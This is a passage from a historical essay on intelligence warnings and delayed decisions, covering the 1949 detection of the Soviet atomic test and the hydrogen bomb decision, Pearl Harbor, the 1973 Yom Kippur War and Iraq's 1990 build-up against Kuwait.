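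British flights supplied further samples from the far side of the Atlantic. According to Hewlett and Duncan's *Atomic Shield*, the official history of the Atomic Energy Commission, American and British officials arranged this help in one night. Late on Friday 9 September, air force officers told Carroll Wilson, the commission's general manager, that the radioactive air was leaving North America and heading for Britain. Telling the British might have broken American law on atomic secrets, but there was no time to check. At six o'clock Wilson telephoned the British representative in Washington, who spent most of the night exchanging teletype messages with London. British aircraft were due to collect samples the next day. Northrup and Rock add that officials first obtained Truman's approval, which the official history does not mention.

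Without the call, the next routine British flight would have been on 14 September, and Burr notes that it might have missed important evidence. Sharing the secret also let Soviet spies at the British embassy learn later how the Americans had detected the test. But the evidence was blowing away, and this was the only part of the investigation with a deadline that officials could see.

By 16 September, 92 special flights had collected more than 500 radioactive samples. The air force's earthquake and sound detectors had apparently recorded nothing. After the announcement, analysts found weak sound signals at two stations, which narrowed down the test's place and time, and the Navy separated plutonium from the Alaskan rainwater. The plutonium pointed to an explosion rather than a reactor accident.

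### What Truman doubted

On 8 September William Webster, the defence secretary's deputy for atomic energy, proposed asking eminent scientists to review the evidence. He expected some people to resist the evidence because it was indirect and the test had come earlier than most experts had predicted. Vannevar Bush, who had directed American scientific research during the war, chaired the panel, which included Oppenheimer.

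By 14 September about 95 per cent of the experts who knew of the data were convinced. Louis Johnson, the defence secretary, sided with the other 5 per cent. The panel met on 19 September with a British delegation present, and by the end of the day it agreed that the debris was consistent with an atomic bomb explosion. The members signed their report the next day. The panel's review added five days to the process after most experts were convinced, and it mainly served to persuade leaders who could not judge the chemistry themselves.

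David Lilienthal, the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, flew back from holiday and saw Truman on the afternoon of 20 September. Truman said he was still not certain the Soviets had the bomb. Even if they did, he had reasons to delay an announcement. Britain had just devalued the pound, strikes threatened at home, and the United Nations General Assembly was meeting in New York. Savage (1949), a State Department official who helped to prepare the announcement, recorded that Secretary of State Dean Acheson and the British foreign secretary, Ernest Bevin, were also advising against making one for the time being.

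Lilienthal still pressed Truman for a frank announcement. Robert Bacher, a former commissioner who had sat on the expert panel, feared that a leak was inevitable because about 300 people already knew. Truman reviewed the evidence with the Joint Chiefs of Staff on 21 September. The next day he told Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, that he would make the news public on 23 September. Northrup and Rock say a last-minute rumour forced the release, but Truman had already chosen the date, so the rumour can have done little more than prevent a further delay.

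In his statement of 23 September, Truman spoke of "an atomic explosion" and did not mention a bomb (Truman, 1949). Hewlett and Duncan suggest that the wording may reflect his remaining doubts.

### Still forecasting 1953

On 20 September, the day after the panel met, the CIA's estimates office issued a paper that gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for the first Soviet bomb. Eleven days earlier, the agency's director had put an atomic explosion at the top of his list of causes.

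Burr attributes the paper to the office's isolation from scientific intelligence. Its analysts were repeating a figure that a specialist committee had agreed on before the test. Secrecy probably contributed, since Hillenkoetter had sent his note to very few people and asked them to guard it closely. The air force was treating the question as urgent while analysts elsewhere kept publishing the old figure.

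Steury (2005), in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*, observes that the office's estimates of when the Soviets would have a bomb became more precise and less accurate. In October 1946 its range was 1950 to 1953. By July 1948 it had settled on mid-1953 as the most likely date and mid-1950 as the earliest possible. It repeated this estimate on 24 August 1949, five days before the test.

The analysts' main error was to believe, from pre-war geological surveys, that the Soviet Union had little usable uranium ore. The Soviets were mining poorer deposits in the Urals. The analysts also assumed that the Soviet programme would take about as long as the American one, but Soviet engineers could use published American findings and stolen secrets, and they knew that a bomb would work.

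Evidence against the forecast had been arriving since December 1946, when a chemical engineer reported that a factory at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, was making very pure calcium, which the Soviets could use to extract uranium metal. By January 1947 the factory was shipping 30 tons a month, enough for up to 60 tons of uranium metal. The United States produced only 3 to 5 tons of calcium a year. Analysts noticed the implication, but they decided that the Soviet programme could not be so large because they assumed the Soviets lacked the ore, when the shipments should have led them to revise that assumption.

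Hillenkoetter told McMahon's committee in October that the agency had been wrong by only a few months. He was measuring from mid-1950, the earliest date the agency had thought a Soviet test possible. The error was almost four years when measured from the date the agency had called most probable.

### Four months over the hydrogen bomb

One part of the reply was a plan to enlarge the plants that produced material for atomic bombs. Officials had drafted it before Truman announced the Soviet test, and he approved it on 19 October, 26 days after the announcement.

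Nobody had prepared a decision on the hydrogen bomb. An atomic bomb splits heavy atoms, while a hydrogen bomb, which officials called the Super, would use an atomic explosion to fuse light ones. Its designers could in theory make it as powerful as they liked by adding fuel. Scientists at Los Alamos had studied the idea for years but did not know whether it would work.

Strauss argued on 30 September that the United States needed a "quantum jump" in weapons to regain its lead. His fellow commissioners were slow to take up the proposal, so on 5 October he described it over lunch to Sidney Souers, the executive secretary of the National Security Council. Souers found that Truman seemed to know nothing about the Super. Truman was interested and wanted Strauss to bring the question to the White House quickly. At least 12 of the 130 days had passed before the president knew he had this choice to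 make.

The commission then asked its General Advisory Committee, a group of scientists under Oppenheimer, for advice. The committee could not meet until the last weekend of October because one member, the physicist Enrico Fermi, was in Italy. The eight members present all agreed that the country should not commit to an all-out effort to build the weapon. They thought a determined programme had a better than even chance of producing it within five years, but the basic theory was unfinished and the programme would need large amounts of tritium, a scarce form of hydrogen.

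They also objected to the weapon because no one could confine its effects to military targets. Six of them called it a weapon of genocide that the United States should renounce unconditionally. Fermi and Isidor Rabi wanted to invite other countries to join in a pledge not to build it. All eight believed existing atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate with, even if the Soviets built a Super.

Lilienthal and two other commissioners recommended against developing the hydrogen bomb. Strauss and Gordon Dean wanted to approach Moscow secretly about international control first, and to go ahead if that failed. Lilienthal delivered their divided report on 9 November. In a 25 November letter to Truman, quoted on the Y-12 weapons plant's history page, Strauss argued that it was unwise to give up any weapon an enemy could be expected to acquire. The Joint Chiefs took a similar view. The two sides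 disagreed about whether American restraint would influence the Soviet Union, and about whether atomic bombs could deter a country that had a much larger bomb.

Truman asked Acheson, Johnson and Lilienthal to advise him, and on 31 January 1950 he directed the commission to continue work on all atomic weapons, including the hydrogen bomb. The commission and its advisers took the first 47 of the 130 days, and the other 83 passed after their report reached the White House.

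### Was the reply too slow?

Kennedy's advisers in 1962 could estimate when the missiles would be ready to fire, but Truman had no such date. The Soviets had shown that they could make a bomb, though nothing suggested an imminent attack. According to Burr, they had only a handful of deliverable weapons at the end of 1951. Officials in 1949 did not know how few the Soviets would have, and air force intelligence believed that Soviet bombers could already reach the north-western United States. But the immediate danger came from atomic bombs, and Truman had approved an increase in US production of those in October.

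The Super was at least three years away, according to the commission's report. Los Alamos could not begin its main calculations until a new computer was finished, and the next weapon tests were due in 1951. Research continued during the debate. Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found a workable design early in 1951, so an order in October 1949 would have sped up work on a design that turned out to be inadequate. It might also have brought more scientists to the problem sooner, but nobody can say whether they would have found a workable design earlier.

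Some participants thought the process was moving too fast. Wilson had wanted a panel to study the issues for several weeks because he doubted that the advisers could settle them in a weekend. Lilienthal hurried the commission's report to Truman because he feared that McMahon and the weapon's other supporters would press the president into a quick decision. But McMahon thought the delay was dangerous because he believed war with the Soviet Union was inevitable.

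Under the act-or-wait rule, waiting was reasonable as long as the option stayed open and the government used the time to learn something. The option did stay open, but the government used the time less well, because the president had to hear of the option through a private lunch and most of the 130 days passed after he had the main technical advice. York later concluded in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb* that the overruled advisers had been basically correct. In his view, the decision itself was the mistake, so making it faster would not have helped.

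The delay over NSC 68, a review of all American security policy, is harder to defend. Truman ordered the review on the day of the hydrogen bomb decision, and in April 1950 officials recommended a very large increase in military spending to offset the Soviet bomb. He did not approve it until 30 September, a year and a week after he announced the Soviet test.

North Korea had invaded the South in June. Burr writes that having the bomb emboldened Stalin to support the invasion, so Washington had faced a deadline without knowing it. The review took ten weeks, so if Truman had ordered it in September 1949, he could have had its recommendations by December, about six months before the invasion. That was probably too little time to raise and equip new forces, but it was enough to ask Congress for the money and show Stalin that the United States was rearming.

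## Why did the warnings of late 1941 not reach Pearl Harbor in time?

Japanese aircraft attacked the US Pacific Fleet at Pearl Harbor, on the Hawaiian island of Oahu, at 7.55 a.m. on Sunday 7 December 1941. American codebreakers had been reading Japan's diplomatic messages for months, and officials in Washington expected war within days. But the two men responsible for defending the base, Admiral Husband Kimmel, who commanded the fleet, and General Walter Short, who commanded the army in Hawaii, saw few of those messages. This gap between those who held the information and those who needed it did much more harm than the delay in 1949, when Truman received a laboratory result two days late with little consequence.

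| Warning | When Americans had it | When the commanders in Hawaii received it |
|---|---|---|
| Japanese request for a plot of ships in harbour | Translated 9 October | Not before the attack |
| War warnings | Sent 27 November | Same day |
| Final diplomatic message, for delivery at 1 p.m. | From about 5 a.m. on 7 December, Washington time | About seven hours after the attack began |
| Radar contact | Just after 7 a.m. on 7 December, Hawaii time | Not before the attack |

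### The plot of ships in harbour

On 24 September Tokyo asked its consul in Honolulu to divide Pearl Harbor into five areas and report which ships lay in each. The US Army took 15 days to translate the message. On 15 November Tokyo asked for reports at least twice a week and told the consul to take extra care over secrecy. This second message took 18 days to translate, until 3 December, according to *Intelligence at Pearl Harbor* (1946), in which the CIA's forerunner, the Central Intelligence Group, summarized the congressional inquiry.

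The Department of Defense's *Dorn Report on Kimmel and Short* (1995) notes that Washington told neither commander that Japanese agents had orders to report where each ship lay in Pearl Harbor. Translation of the orders was slow, but it was finished by 9 October, almost two months before the attack. The larger problem was that no senior officer in Washington saw the orders as important. Japan was also collecting details of naval installations at Seattle, San Diego, Panama and Manila. The congressional committee did not think the orders proved a plan to bomb the harbour, but it held that Washington should have told Hawaii of such a particular interest in the fleet's base, along with other intelligence.

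Some messages stayed unread until after the attack. In one, Tokyo asked for the first time about some of the fleet's defences at Pearl Harbor. The codebreakers were short-staffed. Laurence Safford, who ran the navy's codebreaking section, complained in 1940 that he had 55 of the 75 staff he was allowed, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command.

### Why so few people could read the messages

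The Americans called the decoded diplomatic messages Magic. If Japan had discovered that its codes were broken, it would have changed them, and the United States would have lost its best source until it broke the new ones. The army and navy therefore gave Magic only to a small group that included the president, the State Department and a few senior officers. The army sent no Magic to Hawaii because it did not trust its own codes to keep the messages secret. The navy sometimes sent Kimmel a paraphrase of Magic or an estimate based on it.

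Kimmel's own codebreakers could not supply the missing intelligence. ibiblio's *Naval Intelligence and Events Preliminary to the Attack*, part of the navy's Hewitt inquiry, explains that the unit at Pearl Harbor had orders to concentrate on Japanese naval communications. The unit could not read the naval codes, so it used ships' call signs and the direction of their signals to estimate the ships' positions.

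In 1944 General George Marshall, the army's chief of staff, wrote to Governor Thomas Dewey, the Republican candidate for president, to explain why the codebreaking secret still mattered. He said decoded messages had let the United States put its few available ships in the right place for the Battle of the Coral Sea in 1942, according to a newspaper held by Papers Past, a New Zealand archive.

The committee accepted that Washington had good reason not to send every message to commanders in the field. It faulted intelligence officers for not using the relevant messages to write estimates, from which the commanders could have learned what to expect without learning the source. In 2001, American agencies again kept information separate from one another.

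### Ten days' notice of war

The navy's message to Kimmel on 27 November began, "This dispatch is to be considered a war warning." It said that talks with Japan had ended and that Washington expected an aggressive move within days. The text, reproduced in OLLI at George Mason University's *Pearl Harbor Warnings*, listed the likely targets as the Philippines, Thailand, the Kra Peninsula and possibly Borneo. It did not mention Hawaii, but it ordered Kimmel to make a suitable defensive deployment.

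The army sent Short a similar warning. He replied on 28 November that he had ordered an alert against sabotage, and nobody in Washington objected. Time magazine reported that General Leonard Gerow, the head of the army's War Plans Division, later took the blame. Gerow said he had thought Short was answering a different message.

The Dorn Report describes the misunderstanding. Kimmel and Short relied on Washington for a tactical warning if Hawaii became a target. Leaders in Washington thought the warning of 27 November would make the two men more vigilant, and did not look closely at what they were doing. By Grabo's standard, the warning was only partly delivered, because Short received it but did not understand what Washington wanted him to do. Washington had more than a week after his reply to correct him.

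### The last night and morning

On 6 December, American codebreakers decoded the first 13 parts of a 14-part Japanese message to the State Department. President Franklin Roosevelt read them at 9.30 that evening and said they meant war, according to the U.S. Army's *Military Intelligence --this week in history*. General Sherman Miles, the head of army intelligence, did not get them to General George Marshall, the army chief of staff, that night, and later accepted full responsibility for the failure.

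The last part began to arrive at about 5 a.m. Washington time. In it Japan broke off the talks, and Tokyo told its ambassador to deliver the message at 1 p.m., which was 7.30 a.m. in Hawaii. When Marshall saw it, he wrote a warning by hand and read it over the telephone to Admiral Harold Stark, the head of the navy. In TimeGhost's *Marshall questioned on Pearl Harbor final warning delay* (1945), Marshall testified that Stark feared another message might confuse commanders they had already alerted. Stark then asked Marshall to have the army commanders show the warning to their naval counterparts.

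Marshall's warning left Washington at about noon. Western Union carried it to San Francisco, and RCA sent it on to Honolulu by radio. Marshall said he learned of this route only later. The signals staff used commercial companies because the army's own radio was defective, according to a memorandum that Miles gave the congressional committee, reported in Papers Past's *Alert Message Delayed*. The U.S. Army's account instead says the telegraph was used because the message was sensitive.

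The telegram reached Honolulu a few minutes before the attack, but a messenger did not deliver it to the army's signals officer until 11.45 a.m. Staff then had to decode it. Short received it about seven hours after the attack began, according to the military website We Are The Mighty.

The slow messenger made little difference, because the attack began before anyone could have decoded the telegram. The last part of the Japanese message arrived nearly eight and a half hours before the attack, and about seven of those hours passed before Marshall's warning left Washington. A working radio link could have given Short an hour or so of warning, enough to man guns and get some fighters into the air but not to move the fleet out of harbour.

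American forces in Hawaii had two further clues that morning. One came just after 7 a.m., about 50 minutes before the attack began, when an army radar station at Opana Point, on the north of Oahu, detected aircraft more than 130 miles away. The operators telephoned the army's information centre, where the duty officer assumed they had seen American bombers due from California. He told them not to worry and did not pass the report on.

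The navy had the other clue. It had sunk a Japanese submarine outside the harbour at about 6.30 a.m. but had not told Short, according to Time's *Pearl Harbor Report*. Admiral Claude Bloch, who commanded the local naval district, wondered if this was the start of an attack but dismissed the thought because of earlier reports of submarines, according to the navy secretary's report in the U.S. Congress hearings. If the duty officer had known about the submarine, he would have had less reason to assume that the aircraft were friendly.

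### Signals and noise

Roberta Wohlstetter's *Pearl Harbor* (1962) offered the best-known explanation of the surprise. She argued that the Americans had plenty of signals, meaning clues that pointed to a particular danger, but could not pick them out from the noise, the mass of irrelevant or misleading clues around them. It was easy to see which messages had mattered after the attack, but before it each had an innocent explanation and many other messages pointed elsewhere.

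The diplomatic intercepts fit her account. Time's *The Congress in History* reports that they repeatedly mentioned Indochina, Thailand and China as places where fighting might start, and gave only a few slight hints of Hawaii. The duty officer's mistake about the radar contact also fits, because American bombers were on their way. But noise does not explain why Marshall's warning arrived late.

Two later studies imply that better sorting of the messages the Americans could read would not have been enough. Parker, in *A New View of Pearl Harbor*, argues that navy analysts might have predicted the attack if they had been able to read the Japanese naval messages they had intercepted. The navy did not decode and translate these until 1945 and 1946. Hanyok, in *Catching the Fox Unaware*, attributes the surprise largely to Japanese radio deception, which hid the existence and purpose of the attacking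 force.

The congressional committee concluded that Kimmel and Short knew enough to prepare without a warning that named Hawaii. Kimmel had written in February 1941 that a surprise attack on Pearl Harbor was possible. In March the two officers in charge of air defence, General Frederick Martin and Admiral Patrick Bellinger, warned that a fast raiding force might arrive without any warning from intelligence. On 2 December Kimmel's intelligence officer reported having no reliable information on four Japanese carriers, and Kimmel accepted the estimate that they were probably in home waters.

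Short assumed that the navy was flying long-range patrols, while Kimmel assumed that the army would have its radar, guns and fighters on alert. On the evening of 6 December, an assistant intelligence officer brought Short a transcript of a telephone call between Honolulu and Japan about aircraft, searchlights and ships. Short and his intelligence chief told him that he was perhaps "too intelligence conscious".

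Noise largely explains why nobody forecast an attack on Pearl Harbor, but it does much less to explain why a major base, told that war was days away, guarded mainly against sabotage. The commanders had enough strategic warning to fly patrols and man the radar all day. Officials in Washington share the blame, because they had read Short's reply and could have told him that sabotage was not the main danger.

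### When should an analyst raise the alarm?

Blum and Paté-Cornell (2018), in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises*, built a mathematical model of how an analyst should weigh a false alarm against a late warning, and applied it to the ten days before Pearl Harbor. It has four parts:

- **Intentions.** The authors assigned probabilities to six possible targets for the Japanese carriers, and to whether the fleet had orders to go there at once or could delay. Before the latest news, they gave Oahu 6.2 per cent and Manila Bay in the Philippines 55.3 per cent. A breakdown in the talks and a report of new Japanese task forces raised these to 9.5 and 85.5 per cent.
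- **Movement.** They divided the Pacific into triangles and estimated, for every 12 hours, the chance that the fleet would move to each neighbouring one. A fleet with immediate orders had only a 5 per cent chance of staying put. An attack became certain once it came within 300 nautical miles of its target.
- **Evidence.** The model starts with the carriers in home waters on 26 November, when the navy last attributed a radio signal to them. It then updates the fleet's probable position and target after every half-day of silence.
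- **Costs.** The authors set the loss from an unexpected attack on Oahu at 1 and the cost of an alert there at 0.00001. They assumed that the fleet needed two days' notice.

The evidence step uses Bayes' rule to calculate how much a new observation should change a probability. The paper's estimated chance of radio silence is 80 per cent if the fleet was in the open Pacific and 50 per cent if it was near the Philippines. If the listening stations were working, each silent half-day therefore multiplied the odds that the fleet was in the open Pacific rather than near the Philippines by 1.6.

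The Office of Naval Intelligence took the silence as a sign that the carriers were still at home. In the model, the probability of silence is 80 per cent for carriers in home waters, but silence was equally consistent with a fleet crossing the open ocean, so it could not show where the carriers were. A fleet with immediate orders, however, was unlikely to have stayed in port.

In the model, war is assumed to be coming, so an alert can be premature but never entirely false. Future costs are discounted by 1.5 per cent a day, so delaying an alert slightly reduces its cost. But waiting also raises the chance that the fleet will arrive before the defenders have had their two days. Every half-day, the model compares the expected cost of an alert now with that of an alert at each later time. If an alert now has the lowest expected cost, the analyst should warn. Otherwise she waits for the next observation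 and repeats the calculation.

In the model, an alert for Oahu is justified on 2 December, five days before the attack, because an unexpected attack on the fleet would do far more harm than the alert. An attack there remains unlikely throughout, and Manila Bay is always a much more probable target. Even on 5 December, the estimated chance of an attack on Oahu within the next four days is only about 0.5%.

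The date depends on numbers that the authors chose with hindsight. They found no record of how leaders in 1941 weighed an alert against a missed attack, and they say they based the values they assigned to each on their own sense of history. The date is particularly sensitive to the assumed loss and to how quickly the fleet was expected to move. The model also cannot show whether an analyst's starting probabilities are wrong.

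The case for an alert is stronger than the case for the exact date. Under the act-or-wait rule, a half per cent chance of attack justifies any measure that would prevent the damage and costs less than half a per cent of it. That limit is 500 times what the authors assumed an alert would cost. But they left lost credibility out of that cost, even though earlier false reports had led Bloch to dismiss the report of the submarine.

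The model also assumes that one analyst can warn one decision-maker directly. In 1941 an analyst in Washington would have had to convince Stark and Marshall, who led separate services, and they would have had to make sure that both Kimmel and Short acted.

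## Why did leaders wait while armies massed in 1973 and 1990?

American analysts had lost track of the Japanese carriers in December 1941, but Israeli analysts could count the Egyptian and Syrian tanks facing them in October 1973, and American analysts watched Iraqi divisions drive to the Kuwaiti border in July 1990. The 1973 and 1990 attacks still surprised leaders because officials disagreed about what the troops were there to do. Israel's prime minister ordered a broad call-up of reserves only on the morning of the attack. The United States did not get permission to base forces in Saudi Arabia until four days after Iraq invaded Kuwait.

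### What Egypt was supposed to be waiting for

Israel had taken Sinai from Egypt and the Golan Heights from Syria in 1967, and it held both with a small regular army. Reservists made up about 80 per cent of its soldiers, and calling them up and moving them to the fronts took at least two days, according to Brookings' *Enigma*, a study of the intelligence failure. In 1972 the Directorate of Military Intelligence promised in writing that it would almost certainly give five or six days' warning.

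The directorate was confident because of a belief that Israelis called "the conception". According to the Agranat Commission (1974), the official inquiry into the war, the belief was that Egypt would not go to war until it had enough air power to strike deep inside Israel and paralyse the main airfields, and that Syria would launch an all-out attack only together with Egypt.

Much of this came from an excellent source, Ashraf Marwan, the son-in-law of Egypt's former president, Gamal Abdel Nasser. Marwan had been selling secrets to Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, since about 1970. He reported that President Anwar Sadat would not attack without long-range bombers to hit Israeli air bases and Scud missiles to deter Israel from bombing Cairo. Both had to come from the Soviet Union. Israeli analysts also reasoned that the Arab states would not start a war because they would lose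 it. In December 1972 General Eli Zeira, the head of military intelligence, called an Egyptian attack "an illogical act" and put its probability very low, though he added that logic did not always work in the region, according to Israel State Archives' *December 1972*.

Sadat eventually chose a smaller war that did not need the missing weapons the analysts had been watching for. Marwan described the plan to Mossad the night before the attack, in a report translated in Israel State Archives' *The fateful telegram to Yisrael Lior*. The Egyptian army would cross the Suez Canal, take a strip about 10 kilometres deep and hold it under the protection of anti-aircraft missiles. Egypt's new medium-range missiles were not yet operational, and some of its pilots were still in the Soviet Union learning to fly a newer fighter.

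### The alert of spring 1973

Israel had prepared for an attack earlier that year. King Hussein of Jordan, who met Israeli leaders in secret although their countries were formally at war, warned Prime Minister Golda Meir in late April and again on 9 May that Egypt and Syria would attack. Other sources gave similar warnings. The army went on an alert called Blue-White, although Zeira thought war very unlikely, and no attack came.

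Meron Medzini, who ran Israel's government press office at the time, writes in *Revisiting the Hussein Warning to Golda Meir* (Middle East Institute, New Delhi) that the Blue-White alert had cost a great deal of money and that the governing party was about to fight an election on the slogan "You never had it so good". He also writes that Sadat and President Hafez al-Assad of Syria put off the war, partly because of the alert and partly because they hoped for results from a summit between the American and Soviet leaders. If so, the alert helped to delay an attack, but in Israel it looked like an expensive mistake.

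The single false alarm in May 1973 strengthened Zeira, who had dismissed the danger, whereas repeated false alarms had discredited Oster in 1940. When Zeira's deputy, General Aryeh Shalev, briefed Meir in early October, he reminded her that military intelligence had been right in May. But Syria had about 250 tanks near the front in May and 850 by October.

### From the king's warning to the eve of war

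Hussein flew to a Mossad guesthouse near Tel Aviv on the evening of 25 September. He told Meir that Egypt and Syria would not put up with the situation much longer, and that a very sensitive source had told him the Syrian army was already in position to attack. Meir asked if Egypt would join, and Hussein replied, "I think they will cooperate."

Hussein gave no date for the attack. According to Marwan, Sadat chose 6 October on the same day Hussein gave his warning and told nobody, so Hussein could hardly have known it. Israel therefore had strategic warning from a very well-informed source 11 days before the attack, more than five times as long as its reserves needed to reach the front.

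Meir telephoned her defence minister, Moshe Dayan, at about midnight. He still thought war unlikely, but he sent another armoured brigade to the Golan Heights, which doubled the number of Israeli tanks there. Brookings credits this decision with saving the front. Dayan could order this modest response without first deciding whether Syria meant to attack.

Zeira and Shalev dismissed the warning as vague and probably guesswork. Lieutenant Colonel Zussia Keniezer, who headed the Jordan desk and had listened to the conversation, told Shalev that the king meant there would be war with both countries soon. Shalev called him an alarmist. Meir left to address a European assembly in Strasbourg and did not return until late on 2 October.

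Direct evidence of Sadat's intentions was scarce. On 2 October he told his war minister when the attack would begin, and two days later at least 93 per cent of Egyptian officers still did not know it was coming, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Over 93% of Egyptian officers did not know about Yom Kippur War*. Analysts could see the army moving to the canal, but Egypt had announced an exercise and had held similar ones before. The analysts interpreted the Syrian deployment as defensive.

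American agencies agreed with the Israelis. The OSD Historical Office, the Pentagon's official historian, quotes a Defense Intelligence Agency summary of 3 October that called the Syrian and Egyptian movements "coincidental". This agreement added little confidence because the Americans were relying on the Israelis. In a document published by the National Security Archive, Ray Cline, the State Department's intelligence chief, said his colleagues had been "brainwashed by the Israelis, who brainwashed themselves".

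### Doubt without a call-up

During the night of 4 October the Soviet Union sent a fleet of aircraft to Cairo and Damascus to take home the families of its advisers. The evacuation was hard to explain as part of an exercise. On 5 October General David Elazar, the chief of staff, put the regular army on its highest alert and reinforced the front lines, although Zeira still judged the chance of war to be low.

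The leaders who met in Tel Aviv that day had begun to have doubts, according to Israel State Archives (2014). Even Zeira was less sure. They thought war was possible, perhaps as early as the next day, Yom Kippur, the holiest day of the Jewish year. But they did not call up the reserves, because they believed the regular army could hold off any attack until the reservists arrived.

That belief mattered as much as the forecast, because waiting was reasonable only if a late response would still work. On the Golan Heights, two Israeli brigades with 177 tanks faced 1,400 Syrian tanks. Along the canal, about 450 soldiers, most of them poorly trained reservists, held 16 small forts against five Egyptian infantry divisions. Only one Israeli armoured division was behind the forts. The Agranat Commission found that the army had no detailed plan for its regular forces to hold both fronts alone against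 a surprise attack. Its planners had counted on military intelligence's promise of a warning, but the commission found no grounds for such an absolute promise. *Forty-Five Years Since the Yom Kippur War*, a study from the Israeli security institute INSS, credits Elazar with a clear approach to managing risk on 5 October, but argues that he and Dayan both underestimated how much the regular army would struggle.

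The leaders also heard a more confident view that war was unlikely than most of the analysts held. By 5 October, five of military intelligence's six senior analysts on Egypt and Syria thought war was certain or highly likely. Ministers and generals did not know this because they received only a single official estimate. Only military intelligence was responsible for assessing intelligence, and Mossad could collect reports but had no authority to challenge that estimate.

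At 4.45 that afternoon, military intelligence received an urgent message explaining why the Soviets were leaving Syria. The Times of Israel describes the message as a warning of the impending war. Zeira did not conclude that war was coming until about 4.30 the next morning, nearly 12 hours later.

The commission held that Elazar should have recommended a partial call-up at the beginning of the week, to keep Israel's forces in proportion to the armies facing them. At the latest, he should have recommended an extensive one on the morning of 5 October, even though Egypt's and Syria's intentions were still unclear. On this reasoning, the size and readiness of the opposing forces were enough to justify a call-up. But calling up the reserves that morning would have left a little over a day before the attack, and they needed two days to get ready. To have all its forces ready on time, Israel had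 to decide by 4 October, before the Soviet airlift and well before Marwan's final warning.

### Ten hours on 6 October

Zvi Zamir, the head of Mossad, met Marwan in London late on 5 October. His warning reached Meir with about ten hours to spare.

| Time on 6 October 1973 | Event | Time left before the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 3.50 a.m. | Meir's military secretary wakes her with the warning | 10 hours 10 minutes |
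| About 4.30 a.m. | Zeira gives notice of war at 6 p.m. | 9 hours 30 minutes |
| 7.30 a.m. | Meir receives the details at her office | 6 hours 30 minutes |
| 8.05 a.m. | Leaders meet to discuss reserves and a first strike | 5 hours 55 minutes |
| 10.15 a.m. | Meir promises the American ambassador not to strike first | 3 hours 45 minutes |
| Noon | Cabinet meets | 2 hours |
| About 2 p.m. | Egypt and Syria attack | None |

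Marwan put the chance of an attack that day at 99 per cent, allowing 1 per cent for Sadat changing his mind. He said it would come "towards evening". By the time Zeira passed the warning on, "towards evening" had become 6 p.m., and commanders prepared for that hour. The Agranat Commission found that the four-hour error further disrupted the call-up and left the regular forces badly placed, especially along the canal.

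At the meeting that began at 8.05, Elazar wanted to mobilise the fighting forces on a large scale. Dayan thought two divisions and the air force would be enough for the moment. Both men accepted by then that war was probable, but Dayan objected to how a full call-up would look abroad. If Israel mobilised every reservist before anyone had fired a shot, he argued, "everyone will say we were the attackers", according to minutes quoted by The Jerusalem Post.

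Meir, who had no military experience, had to choose between them. She sided with Elazar, saying that if war was coming, Israel should be in the best possible position. The commission praised her for deciding quickly. More than four hours had passed since the telephone call, partly because two ministers had to come from their homes outside the city. Even if she had decided at 4 a.m., the army would have had only ten of the 48 hours it needed.

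Elazar also proposed a first strike to destroy the Syrian air force, hit the anti-aircraft missiles and leave Israeli pilots free to support the troops. Dayan opposed this too. According to the Israel State Archives' *War with Egypt and Syria breaks out*, Meir formally put off the decision but had in effect rejected the idea. She expected to need American weapons and diplomatic support within days. Henry Kissinger, the US secretary of state, had advised two successive Israeli ambassadors that Israel must never let itself be accused of starting a war.

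Meir gave her promise to the American ambassador, Kenneth Keating, at 10.15. Kissinger was in New York, where an aide woke him at 6.15 a.m., about a quarter past noon in Israel. That left him less than two hours to try to prevent the war. He passed the promise on to the Soviet Union and Egypt, and told an Israeli diplomat that doing so had committed the United States to Israel's restraint.

It is hard to judge whether the benefits of restraint outweighed the military disadvantage. INSS argues that rejecting the strike made the regular army's task harder. On the night of 7 October, the Israeli ambassador argued that Meir's decision gave the United States a moral obligation to supply aircraft, and Kissinger praised her for the decision. This does not show that Washington would have refused help if Israel had struck first.

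Zamir's telegram also suggested a much easier step, which was to give details of the plan to the news agencies. Marwan thought this might stop the attack by showing Egyptian commanders that they had lost the advantage of surprise. Meir did want Egypt and Syria to know that Israel was aware of their plans, but she asked for the message to go through the Americans, and only a few hours before the attack. Marwan's idea might not have worked. He reported that the Egyptians had noticed Israel's lack of reaction and thought Israel might be watching and ready to destroy their army, yet Sadat still went ahead.

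The sirens sounded at about 2 p.m., while the cabinet was still meeting. "So they did surprise us, after all," Meir said. By the next day Syrian forces had almost reached the bridges over the Jordan, and the Egyptians had surrounded many of the forts on the canal. Israel later pushed back the attack, with heavy casualties.

The commission recommended removing Zeira, Shalev and Elazar from their posts, so in this case individuals did bear the blame for inaction. It judged Dayan less harshly because it held that a minister need not order more precautions than his generals recommend. But on the morning of 6 October, Dayan had argued for a smaller call-up than his chief of staff recommended.

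### Sixteen days on the Kuwaiti border

In 1990 Iraq was recovering from an eight-year war with Iran. Its president, Saddam Hussein, accused Kuwait of waging economic war by pumping too much oil and driving down the price. On 17 July he threatened Kuwait in a speech, and American agencies received the first unconfirmed reports of a troop build-up in southern Iraq.

| Date in 1990 | Event | Days from the invasion |
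|---|---|---|
| 17 July | Saddam's speech and first reports of a build-up | −16 |
| 19 July | Reports of two divisions moving towards Kuwait | −14 |
| 24 July | US Central Command declares a "significant threat" | −9 |
| 27 July | US officials tell Kuwait's ambassador that Iraq will invade | −6 |
| 1 August | US agencies warn that invasion is imminent | −1 |
| 2 August | Iraq invades Kuwait | 0 |
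| 6 August | Saudi Arabia agrees to accept US forces | 4 |
| 8 August | First US fighters arrive | 6 |

*A Chronology of Defense Intelligence in the Gulf War* (Shellum, 1997) records day by day what the Defense Intelligence Agency saw and wrote. By 22 July 1990 the agency's analysts had counted 305 modern tanks, 167 armoured carriers and 198 artillery pieces north of Kuwait's border, and more than 3,000 vehicles were driving south from Baghdad. On 25 July the agency judged that Iraq could take all of Kuwait in five days.

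The agency gave conflicting accounts of what Iraq intended. On 19 July its senior officer for the Middle East told the director that the activity was "not a rehearsal", and the message went on to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The next day the agency wrote in its digest that a significant use of force was unlikely. The assessment of 25 July found that Iraq could conquer Kuwait but also called military action unlikely. On 27 July the agency reported in its digest that tensions were easing, while the senior Middle East officer and other analysts met Kuwait's ambassador at the Pentagon and told him unequivocally that Iraq was going to invade.

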